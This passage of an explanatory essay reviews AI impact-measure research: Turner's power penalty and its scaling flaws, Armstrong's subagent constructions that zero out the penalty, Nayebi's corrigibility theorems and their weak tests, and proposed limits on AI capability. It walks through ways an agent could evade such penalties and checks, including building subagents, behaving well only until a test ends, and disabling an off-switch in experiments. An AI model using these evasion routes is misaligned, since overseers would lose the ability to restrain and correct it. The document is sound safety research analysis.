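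Turner's second change rescaled the penalty so that it would still matter when measured gains are small. He divided by what the agent loses by doing nothing, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅), instead of by the value of doing nothing. For the robot, the new divisor is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, which raises the penalty for seizing the factory from 0.12 to 1.11. If the agent loses nothing by doing nothing, the divisor is zero, and the agent does nothing.

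Accepting the order now incurs a penalty seven times as large as seizing the factory, even though the robot is giving up power. Turner's final change was to penalise only increases:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(V_a-V_\varnothing,\,0\big)}{V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)}$$

The formula no longer penalises losses, so it doesn't protect a vase that is irrelevant to the robot's task. Krakovna objected that the formula can't prevent side effects even in principle. Turner agreed that it would do badly in SafeLife, but he was designing it for superhuman agents, which he thought would do most of their damage by gaining power.

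He tested the formula on one grid, Correction, where the model-free agent with random auxiliary goals had disabled its off-switch at every λ up to 1. With the new penalty, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less.

### The size of the gain cancels out

That result looks encouraging, but the new scale has a strange consequence. Suppose that the agent's best action and doing nothing bring the same reward now. Doing nothing then costs the agent only the difference in what comes later, so

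$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\,(V_a-V_\varnothing)$$

The gain V_a − V_∅ is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the penalty is always λ/γ. With γ = 0.9, this is the 1.11λ in the table, and it would be the same even if the factory were a thousand times as productive.

The penalty is also 1.11λ if the agent takes one step across an empty room. Suppose a robot will earn a reward of 1 when it reaches a doorway. Each step towards the doorway raises the robot's attainable utility by bringing the reward closer, and every step except the last incurs the same penalty as seizing the factory. Turner later conceded that the formula penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, which he called "weird".

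This casts doubt on the Correction result. At the discount rate in those experiments, 0.996, each step towards the goal incurs a penalty of about λ. Eight steps cancel a reward of 1 when λ = 0.125, exactly the threshold Turner found. The agent may have left the off-switch alone only because going to the goal was no longer worth the penalty. If so, it would also have stayed put in a grid with no switch.

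The same problem undermines Turner's method of lowering λ until the agent does something useful. He proved that the method works if catastrophic plans have a sufficiently large impact compared with reasonable ones. For example, suppose a reasonable plan is worth 0.3 and has a total penalty of 1 before multiplying by λ. Suppose also that no catastrophe is worth more than 1 and that every catastrophe has a total penalty of at least 10. The reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing once λ falls below 0.3, while a catastrophe could do so only below 0.1. As the designers lowered λ, they would therefore see useful work before any catastrophe became better than doing nothing.

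The final formula doesn't provide this tenfold difference. Suppose the designers tune their robot in a building with no factory, on an errand that takes five steps. The reward of 1, discounted over those steps, is worth 0.66, and the penalties for the first four steps come to 3.8λ. The robot stays where it is until the designers lower λ below about 0.17. If it later comes across the factory, the penalty for seizing it will be less than 0.2, while the factory is worth 9 and the best alternative is worth 2.3. Deterring the robot would take a λ of about 6, and with a λ that high it would never have run the errand.

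Krakovna had suspected that an agent with this penalty would either do nothing or pursue its task as if there were no penalty, depending on λ. She suggested a test in which the agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while also taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, there should be some value of λ at which the agent puts the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world.

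### Small gains, short steps and single-step rewards

An agent might also gain power gradually. Suppose it meets 24 unexpected opportunities in succession, each lasting one step and raising its attainable utility by a tenth. Its attainable utility is then almost ten times what it was. Under Turner's earlier scale, which divides by the value of doing nothing, each opportunity incurs a penalty of about 0.1λ, or 2.4λ in total, whereas a single tenfold leap would incur 9λ. Gradual gains incur a smaller total penalty because the scale grows with the agent's power.

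The final scale reverses the agent's incentive, favoring a single leap over a series of small gains. At γ = 0.9, each small gain incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, which adds up to about 27λ, while the leap incurs 1.11λ only once.

The penalty also depends on how the designer divides up time. A ten-hour errand has nine penalised steps if each step lasts an hour, but nearly 36,000 if each lasts a second. The total penalty grows accordingly, although the robot does the same thing. The formula lacks this advantage of idealised AUP, which was supposed to work however the agent represented the world.

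The penalty doesn't count some harmful plans as gains. It exempts reward in the current step, so a very fast agent could do a great deal of damage within one long step. Krakovna's virus-designing AI would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, which makes it better at its task, but not for starting a pandemic, which doesn't. An agent might also build a subagent to do the work while the agent's own measured ability stays the same.

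Shah judged that random auxiliary goals are a reasonable stand-in for power, although an agent searching hard enough could cheat them, and that the own-goal penalty loses this advantage. The resulting method resembles satisficing, or settling for a plan that is good enough. About a year after proposing the formula, Turner came to a similar view and now thought it better to penalise gains in average attainable utility than gains in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal. That means returning to a measure that a superhuman agent might cheat.

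### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger (2019) raised an objection in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that would apply even to a perfect formula. Designers normally include the penalty in the training objective. If training produces a model with a different goal, the penalty need not affect what the model does. Adding a carefully designed power penalty to its reward would not restrain the robot that learned to look for green mats, unless training had also taught it to avoid power.

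Hubinger accepts that changing the objective might happen to make an aligned model the easiest one for training to find. He is sceptical of relying on this because it would be hard to know whether it had worked.

Hubinger argues that if the model does learn the objective it was given, the penalty would have to capture basically everything people might care about, and designers who could write such a penalty would have little use for it. A contributor to the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* similarly argued that someone who had already solved the alignment problem would probably use an impact measure to implement the solution, but that studying impact separately didn't seem to bring the solution any closer.

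The objection that the penalty is unnecessary seems less damaging than the one about learned goals. The penalty only has to leave people with enough control to correct the agent; Turner never intended it to protect each valuable thing directly. If the catastrophic convergence conjecture is right, limiting the agent's power would preserve that control. Such a limit may well be easier to specify than the whole of human values.

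However, this defence works poorly for the own-goal penalty. Shah asked why limiting an AI's ability to pursue its own goal should preserve people's ability to pursue theirs. The only connection between the two is the AI's general power, and the final formula can't distinguish seizing a factory from crossing a room.

Hubinger also thinks impact measures would help with inner alignment if researchers could inspect a model's internal workings and confirm that it follows a limit on impact. The model would then have to be trained, in part, to convince an overseer that it follows the limit. Hubinger thinks looking for corrigibility inside the model is more promising than looking for low impact.

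### Turner's later view

Turner largely conceded the point about inner alignment. He wrote that he had no good explanation of how impact measures would scale to very advanced AI, or help significantly with a model that had learned the wrong goal. Even leaving inner alignment aside, he gave only a 25% probability that any simple formula would prevent catastrophe. He also worried that the first developer to set λ too low, or to drop the penalty, could undo everyone else's caution.

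He continued the research because he thought it clarified what people were arguing about. Before the power-seeking theorems, someone might have dismissed the worry by observing that chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet. Now others can ask that person which goals they have in mind and whether chimpanzees act optimally.

Turner has since added a warning to several of these essays that they treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now regards as a seriously misleading way to think about AI. Putting a power penalty in the reward would change what a network learns, but the network might not try to keep its penalties low. The inequality between the two attainable utilities remains true, but it describes the best possible scores under two reward functions, and a trained network may not be trying to maximize either.

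*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training an attitude towards resources instead of penalising power. The AI would treat each additional dollar as worth less than the one before, so it would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the AI values money at its square root, for instance, the $40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble only 5. A misaligned AI with this attitude might accept a modest payment for good behaviour rather than risk a rebellion that would probably fail. Nobody would have to measure how much power each action brings, which avoids the difficulties with baselines and scales. But training would have to instil this attitude in a model that failed to learn the right goal, and an AI confident of winning would have much less reason to take the payment.

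## Can building another agent defeat the penalty?

Every version of AUP so far measures what one agent can attain. If that agent builds a subagent, the subagent's abilities may not count. Stuart Armstrong analyzed this problem in a series of posts in February 2020 and collected the results in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

### Two buttons and a spare robot

A robot moves around a grid. Its task reward is 1 when any robot first steps on a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a red button. A robot d steps from the red button has an attainable utility of γᵈ for the auxiliary goal. This robot starts eight steps away, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43.

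Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one runs past the red button, while the long one takes 28 steps and never comes within eight steps of it. Suppose the penalty counts only gains and uses the inaction baseline, in which the robot stays at its starting point. The short corridor would bring the robot within one step of the red button, raising its attainable utility by 0.47 to 0.9. If λ is high enough, the robot takes the long corridor instead, and discounting reduces its reward to 0.05.

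But the parts of a second robot are lying next to the first, which can use them to avoid the penalty:

1. The builder assembles the second robot's body without its legs. The builder hasn't moved, so it is still eight steps from the red button.
2. It installs a program that it cannot change later. The subagent will wait until the builder is clearly not heading for the red button, then take the short corridor to the blue button without stepping on the red one.
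3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.
4. It does nothing from then on.

The table gives the attainable utilities for the red button, and the penalty before multiplying by λ.

| Situation | Builder | Subagent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing built yet | 0.43 | – | 0 |
| Builder walks down the short corridor itself and is next to the red button | 0.90 | – | 0.47 |
| Subagent is three steps from the red button | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0 |
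| Subagent is next to the red button | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Subagent is on the blue button, behind a one-way door | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The subagent needs nine steps to reach the blue button. If building the subagent takes five steps, the reward arrives after 14 steps and is worth 0.23, more than four times as much as the long walk. Building is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 steps.

The penalty is zero because the builder's attainable utility is what it could get if the builder itself switched to pursuing the red button, and the builder is still eight steps from the button. The penalty stays at zero only because the builder has given up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed when the builder shouted "go south", the builder could have the red button pressed in one step, and its attainable utility would be 0.9.

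The penalty still partly constrains the subagent in this example. If the subagent were going to step on the red button, the builder could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the builder's attainable utility would rise. The penalty therefore now applies to pressing the red button rather than to being able to press it.

That is a much weaker restriction, as an earlier example in Armstrong's *Appendix* shows. In that example, the corridor has alcoves containing devices that permanently enable a robot to teleport anywhere, and a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting. With the penalty, a lone robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest device. If it can build a subagent, it stays where it is while the subagent walks into an alcove, gains the kind of power the penalty was meant to stop a robot from gaining, and teleports to the blue button.

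### The same trick with many auxiliary goals

A longer list of auxiliary goals doesn't help much. Suppose a builder has three auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Building an obedient helper that doubled all three would result in a penalty of 20, or 1 after dividing by the scale. Armstrong's *In theory* describes a helper that results in no penalty. On its first step, this helper dismantles itself if the builder has started to pursue an auxiliary goal, and otherwise does whatever is best for the builder's task.

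The Q-value of building the helper assumes that the builder will pursue auxiliary goal i from the next step onwards. On that assumption, the helper dismantles itself and leaves the builder where it would have been anyway. Therefore, for every auxiliary goal,

$$Q_i(s,\text{build})=Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

and the penalty is zero. The builder never does pursue an auxiliary goal, so the helper never dismantles itself.

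Dismantling isn't essential either. Suppose the helper could raise the builder's attainable utility for the first goal from 10 to 16 or lower it to 2. If the helper promised to help with probability 4/7 and hinder otherwise, the builder's attainable utility would stay at 10. The helper can observe which goal the builder is pursuing, so it needs to balance helping and hindering for only one goal at a time.

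The builder does not have to work out these promises itself. It could give the subagent the same objective, including the penalty, which would still refer to the *builder's* abilities. A capable subagent would then have its own reason to keep those abilities steady. In the extreme case that Armstrong describes, the subagent seals the builder in a box and promises to obey certain orders that the builder will never give.

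### Baselines, gains and losses

The stepwise baseline is the most vulnerable to subagents, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, whatever its subagent does. The agent can be penalized only while it is building the subagent, and in the grid it isn't, because it stays eight steps from the red button whether it fits a part or does nothing.

Rollouts restore some of the protection. If the rollout simulates inaction and the builder really does nothing, the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to behave in both. Armstrong treats this case as an inaction baseline that starts when the builder creates the subagent.

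Under the inaction baseline, it matters whether the penalty covers gains or losses. Suppose the subagent has no legs, so the builder has to give up its own legs. If the builder was 15 steps from the red button, its attainable utility falls from 0.21 to 0, and a penalty for losses applies. The builder can avoid this penalty by making the subagent obedient, because it can then order the subagent to press the button. But this preserves the builder's ability to get the button pressed, which is what a penalty for losses is meant to ensure.

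AUP penalises both gains and losses in attainable utility, so the subagent must be ready to press the red button when ordered, but slow enough that the order is worth no more than the builder's original attainable utility. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card.

Under the inaction baseline, building a subagent mostly defeats the protection against gains but not the protection against losses. This is a serious problem for AUP because Turner and colleagues penalised gains specifically to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it is more robust to subagents when it uses the inaction baseline, but it never restricted gains.

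Turner hoped that using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal would close the loophole, because a subagent that limited the builder's ability to earn that reward would seem to defeat the purpose of building it. Armstrong replied with a timing trick. Suppose the subagent takes three steps to build. If the builder finishes on time, the subagent holds both robots still for one step before starting work. If the builder finishes a step late, the subagent starts at once. Work begins at the same moment either way, so at each step the builder can attain just as much by pausing as by continuing to build. The penalty for building is therefore zero, and once the subagent exists, the builder does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

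The underlying problem can arise without a second agent. An agent's attainable utility depends on what it could do later, so the agent can lower that utility by restricting its own future actions. In the grid, a robot that locked its steering could walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards the button.

### What the argument assumes

The trick works only under several conditions. The subagent's work must count towards the task, although if the builder has to be the one to press the blue button, the subagent could carry the builder to it. The subagent must be able to tell what the builder is doing. The builder must be able to bind the subagent to a program before the subagent becomes useful, because a nearly finished robot that could still take any program would itself be a source of power.

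The general proof also assumes that the builder can create the subagent in a single action. Armstrong acknowledges that construction is the part of the argument most open to criticism. He shows that a robot can build a subagent without penalty in simple grids, then argues that a superintelligent agent could probably do so in most situations, since nobody has proved it impossible elsewhere. The lack of an impossibility proof is fairly weak evidence, but the builder doesn't need a penalty of exactly zero. If every useful action incurs some penalty, building a subagent only has to incur less than doing the work directly, and a subagent that can finely adjust the builder's abilities may be the best way to achieve that.

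None of the AUP experiments tested whether an agent could defeat the penalty by building another agent. The small grids had no spare robots, and the SafeLife agents could create living cells but not other agents. The problem therefore casts doubt on Turner's hope that the penalty would restrain agents far more capable than people, but not on the experimental results. In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

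### Attempts at repair

An obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as the builder's own. The penalty would then depend on the most the pair could attain if *both* pursued the auxiliary goal. With the subagent next to the red button, that maximum is 0.9 instead of 0.43, and the penalty is 0.47, the same as if the builder had walked there itself.

To calculate this, the designer must specify what counts as a subagent and what it could have done. Armstrong imagines the builder rolling a boulder down the corridor instead. The boulder passes next to the red button, but it makes no sense to ask what it could attain if it decided to turn south. A robot with a fixed program can't turn south either, because its program determines its path much as momentum determines the boulder's. It's unclear why we should count one as an agent and not the other.

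Another repair is to penalise building the subagent. For example, an auxiliary goal could reward every state except the one just before the subagent exists. An agent that does nothing stays in that state, while one that builds the subagent leaves it, so building changes the attainable utility. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this again requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects nobody can give.

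He also pointed out that a penalty for building a subagent deters the agent only if it exceeds the total penalty for the alternatives. Suppose building the subagent incurs a single penalty of 0.5, while working directly incurs 0.02 on each of 100 steps, or 2 in total. The agent would still build the subagent. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties equally.

A designer could avoid having to define subagents by penalising any increase in *anybody's* ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. But the penalty would then cover people too, so a medical robot would have a reason not to cure a patient, who could do much more once healthy.

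The designer could instead penalise changes in the world rather than in abilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with their billions of variables. It then doesn't matter who causes a change, so under the inaction baseline the agent can't avoid the penalty by building a subagent. But the penalty no longer restricts power. A robot could learn to teleport as long as it didn't disturb the variables, and by the time it did disturb them, it might be too late to stop it.

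### Ranked objectives and inherited values

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires every subagent to have the same safety objectives as its maker, so that nobody has to measure the subagent's power from outside. The objectives are meant to satisfy a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues. Under that definition, an agent must accept shutdown without seeking it, build only subagents that also accept it, and otherwise pursue its task.

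Nayebi argues that a single ordinary reward function can't do all this in every environment. For instance, if an action would permanently replace the agent's rewards with a much larger constant, the agent will take it. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, weighted so that no gain on a lower-priority objective can make up for a failure on a higher-priority one.

In the basic game, an assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or switch itself off. A human who receives a proposal either approves it or switches the assistant off. Neither the human nor the assistant can see everything about the world. The example weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the smallest possible impact penalty above zero is 0.5.

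| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | minus any change in the chance that the off-switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | minus a version of the AUP penalty, between 0 and 1 | 5 |
| Task | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

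An assistant always waits for approval because its worst score when it waits is higher than its best score when it doesn't. Without approval, it can score at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. If it waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task, it still scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2.

The impact penalty allows for the assistant's uncertainty about the world:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\Big|$$

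Each of the k auxiliary functions u_i gives the next state a score from 0 to 1. The assistant averages that score over its beliefs about the next state, once using its beliefs if it does nothing (b∅) and once using its beliefs given its actual move (b′). If a move lowers one score from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves a second unchanged, the penalty is 0.15.

Unlike a Q-value, this penalty doesn't depend on the assumption that the assistant will switch to pursuing an auxiliary goal, so the assistant gains nothing by promising to dismantle a helper if it ever does switch. But the penalty detects power only if the designer has chosen scores that respond to power. Nayebi's examples include the chance that someone else could switch the assistant off on the next step and whether the assistant's own objectives are unchanged.

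### The theorems

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round. With suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero, and does its task as well as it can within those limits. The result holds even if the human makes poor decisions.

A second theorem allows for imperfect training. Let ε be the assistant's planning error plus four times the largest error in its learned objectives. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most Cε, where C depends on how far the weights exceed the required minimum. With the weights in the table, C = 3.2, so if ε is 0.01, the chance of any of these failures is at most 3.2%.

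Neither theorem guarantees that the assistant is useful. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves every proposal when each is worth −2 and shutting down would be worth −1. The assistant is perfectly corrigible, but the human would be better off without it. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever that looks better, and that shutting it down at the start does no harm on average.

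The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create subagents, but its conditions are very demanding. An assistant might break a rule now to gain more later, so each safety objective has to outweigh everything that later rounds could offer. Low impact can outweigh at most its own weight, α₄. The three higher weights must each exceed α₄, so more than 4α₄ is at stake in every later round, and the difference between the best and worst results is twice that. The condition therefore requires

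$$\alpha_4>8\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. At that discount rate, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1% of an immediate one.

The July 2025 version of the proof gives a limit of up to 1/3 on the discount rate, but it ignores that raising the fourth weight also means raising the three above it. For higher discount rates, it suggests capping the rewards but does not show that the ranking would still hold.

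The bounds are also weak over many rounds. The limit on the chance of failure includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ⋯, with one term for each round. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error by more than a billion. A separate bound covers the gradual loss of human control when the assistant breaks none of the rules. After ten rounds, it guarantees only that the chance of near-total loss is at most about 95%.

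### How far this answers Armstrong

The third theorem handles subagents by assumption. Nayebi defines the game's "spawn" action so that every new agent inherits the five objectives. If the assistant can create agents only this way, it can't build Armstrong's subagent, because any new agent would also have to wait for approval.

But Armstrong's robot picks up parts and puts them together rather than using a labelled action, and it could achieve much the same result with a boulder. A rule about spawning applies to such cases only if someone can define which actions create an agent, and Armstrong thinks nobody can.

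The impact penalty doesn't cover what a subagent without the right objectives does after it is created. The published version, from February 2026, uses the stepwise baseline, which compares each of the assistant's actions with doing nothing at that step. Once the subagent exists, its actions are part of what happens when the assistant does nothing, so the assistant incurs no penalty for them.

Deference gives better protection. The assistant needs approval for every action, including picking up the first part, so a human has a chance to refuse. This could well stop the robot in the grid. It is much less reassuring when the assistant is more capable than the human and proposes thousands of harmless-looking steps. The assistant can't lie about the steps, but the human still has to understand their combined effect. Nayebi argues that the impact penalty blocks true but misleading statements,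 though this again depends on the designer having chosen the right scores.

Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the objectives, and proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that violates corrigibility if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A method that worked for all such agents could also determine whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and designers can choose to build agents that are easier to check.

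Nayebi proves that a tester can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps by running it many times. However, the procedure in the paper's July 2025 version passes an agent if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs would almost certainly pass. An agent that behaves well until the test is over would too. One of Armstrong's subagents, for example, is programmed to do nothing for two turns and then do as it pleases.

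## Why might an aligned AI need as much influence as an unaligned one?

Even if no subagent could evade the penalty, an AI that avoids gaining power will usually achieve less than one that seeks it. Its makers and users therefore have a reason to weaken the penalty or switch to another system.

### What restraint costs

Turner acknowledged that impact measures impose a steep "alignment tax", meaning the performance, time or money that developers give up to make a system safer, and that competition would push them to cut corners. Developers have to build the penalty, and it takes extra computation. Training also takes longer if they lower λ gradually, as he recommended.

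The finished agent would be less capable too. Turner expected even idealised AUP agents to be competitive only on tasks of limited scope, such as putting apples on plates, construction work or perhaps answering questions. A shop could use such an agent to stack shelves, but one running the whole business would have to pass up most chances to expand.

The disadvantage grows if an agent can reinvest what it gains. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One uses a restrained AI and grows by 5% a year, while the other grows by 10%. After 25 years, the first firm has more than tripled in size but has only 24% of their combined business.

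A reader of Turner's essays suggested that the penalty would also stop an AI from gaining power for its user, which might lead people to build AIs without the penalty. Turner replied that idealised AUP doesn't directly penalise gains in the user's power, and that any indirect effect would depend on the details. In practice, the user's power is hard to separate from the AI's. An AI that makes its owner rich can often do more itself, because the owner has more money to spend on its projects.

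Christiano objected more broadly that he couldn't see what "low impact" would mean for the AI systems he wanted, which would help people negotiate, enforce agreements and improve their institutions while the world changed faster and faster. The outcomes he feared didn't obviously involve more impact than the ones he hoped for. He thought low impact made sense in a world where everyone had already agreed not to transform things with AI and worried only about doing so by accident, but he considered that world unlikely.

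### Limits that every developer shares

Restraint is less of a disadvantage if competitors practise it too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published in November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

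*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind. But its proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

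OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't depend on the later training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the supporting figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower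 loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit but show how a lab could cheat. Perplexity becomes infinite when a model assigns zero probability to something that then appears in the text. A lab could therefore train a highly capable model never to use the letter Z and report the worst possible score. Auditors would probably notice this trick, but they might miss subtler versions.

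Their other worry is that while a limit is working, labs would go on discovering better training methods without using them, and a company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once and catch up very quickly. Turner had the same fear about the first developer to drop an impact penalty. A shared limit reduces the disadvantage of complying, but it can also increase what a developer gains by breaking it.

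A limit also doesn't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Some researchers, such as the computer scientist Boaz Barak, want people to keep control of AI by monitoring it, and also want aligned AIs to keep their lead over misaligned ones. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, this plan also needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. An AUP agent would be bad at keeping that lead, because aligned AIs can't stay ahead of rivals that are gaining power unless they or their users gain power too.

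### Ninety-nine groups and one unaligned AI

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor worked out one answer to how much they would have to gain. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action and receives a share of some total. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so one player can gain only if others lose. The game is symmetric if it doesn't matter who takes which action, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. The shares may also depend on a fact X that nobody knows, such as where the richest ore lies.

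Suppose 100 players hold equal resources. Ninety-nine of them are groups of humans with aligned AIs, and the last is an unaligned AI.

1. The unaligned AI follows some policy, which may include random choices.
2. Each human group adopts the same policy and makes its own random choices independently.
3. All 100 players are now doing the same thing, so by symmetry each expects the same share, e.
4. The shares add up to 1, so

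$$100e=1,\qquad e=0.01,\qquad 99e=0.99$$

The humans together expect 99% of the total, whatever X turns out to be. If the unaligned AI digs in the north and the ore is in the south, the humans copy its mistake and don't fall behind. Taylor studied the problem because an aligned AI might have poor beliefs about the world, and copying keeps its users from falling behind because of them.

However, the 99% is an average. If the winner takes everything, each player has a 1% chance of winning, and the humans have a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. People who cared mostly about avoiding that outcome might accept a smaller average share to make it less likely.

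Under Taylor's general theorem, a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can guarantee itself an expected share of at least (k−1)/k of the total if it knows the other side's policy. Suppose humans control 70 players and an unaligned AI controls 30. The humans can form two groups of 30, with ten players left over, and have each group copy the AI. The AI then expects at most a third of the total, so the humans expect at least two thirds. If the split is 60 to 40, the humans can form only one group of 40, and their guarantee falls to a half. A reader found that the theorem's guarantee can't be improved, because in some games a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players can't get more than half.

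A minority has no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks a number between 1 and 1,000, and only those who pick the most popular number receive anything. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a random number, the other 49 can only guess it, and together they expect less than 0.1% of the total. Humans could lose such a game if unaligned AIs held most of the resources.

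Shah thought that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. But in the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing post, he was unsure how they would reach that position. In the scenarios that worried him most, developers deploy AIs without having solved alignment, and the unaligned AIs then gain most of the resources. Taylor's theorem doesn't address how this happens, because it takes the starting shares as given.

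Copying raises practical problems too. A small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that required all 99 human groups to share a secret would be fragile. Taylor's plan requires people to share secrets only within groups as small as the opponent.

A harder problem is that players in the real world start from different positions. If an unaligned AI in a port buys the docks, a group far inland can't do the same. It has to copy the strategy more abstractly, such as by buying whatever the local trade depends on. Taylor had no general method for translating strategies this way and left the problem for further work.

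### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is, in effect, that such a translation exists. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player has no winning strategy at noughts and crosses. If the second player had one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. "Stealing" here only means using a strategy that the other player could have used.

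The assumption concerns *flexible* influence because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips already knows its goal, so it can put all its resources into machines that only make paperclips. Suppose one investment gives its owner attainable utilities of 10, 0 and 0 for three goals, and another gives 6, 6 and 6. An AI with the first goal chooses the first investment. Users who think each goal is equally likely to be theirs expect about 3.3 from the first investment and 6 from the second.

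Flexible influence is thus close to power in Turner's sense. The assumption implies that people lose little by keeping their options open. If the best flexible investment gave only 2, 2 and 2, the paperclip AI would achieve five times as much of its goal as the users could achieve of any goal.

Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but he finds it plausible enough to treat as a default. The assumption is easiest to support for gathering money, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would do and put the money in a different bank account. Some other strategies can be copied by a majority from a minority, but not the other way round. For example, an agent can gain by working mainly with others who share its values, but this helps little if those values are rare.

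Christiano also argues that people can decide later without losing much. The resources available in the long run depend mostly on distant stars that we can't yet influence. Settling space sooner would bring in a little more, but our decisions can change the date only by decades, while stars change over billions of years. Apart from the risk of extinction, our decisions mainly affect how much weight different preferences will have. He meant strategy-stealing as an interim arrangement, to last perhaps a thousand years at most, until people could give their AIs better-founded beliefs. Most of the universe's resources would still be available to them then.

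The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the word "assumption" was misleading, because Christiano seemed to be proposing a goal. Researchers would look for ways the claim could fail, then try to make it true. Dai also pointed out that people sometimes used the phrase for a stronger claim, that matching an unaligned AI's influence would lead to a good outcome. That doesn't follow from the assumption, since people could keep all their influence and then use it badly.

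### What the aligned AI would do

Imagine an unaligned AI that wants to cover the Earth in paperclip factories. Its best plan might start with buying a computing company, spending the profits on robotics research and building a good reputation with governments. Paperclips might not come into it for decades. An aligned AI with similar abilities would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It looks for the plan that an unaligned AI in its position would find. It doesn't need to watch a real unaligned AI, because it can use equally good methods to discover the same facts about how to gain influence.
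2. It keeps the computing company, the research and the reputation, and drops the paperclips. If it knows nothing about its users' values, it looks for whatever would be useful for a wide range of long-term goals.
3. It rejects anything with costs that its users would consider serious, such as sabotaging a competitor's factory.
4. It carries out what is left on the users' behalf. The shares and profits belong to them, and the AI makes sure that they stay in control of the company.
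5. It asks them later what they want to do with their position.

The second step is for the AI to increase roughly the quantity that AUP penalises, so the plan's safety depends on the last two steps.

Dai questioned the first step. An unaligned AI finds its plan by working backwards from a fixed long-term goal, but an aligned AI that leaves such goals to its users has nothing to work backwards from, so it can't literally run the same search. Christiano answered that the assumption is that a good plan for a long-term effect has a counterpart that gains flexible influence. His answer clarifies the claim but gives little more reason to believe it.

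### Can an AI defer to its users and still keep up?

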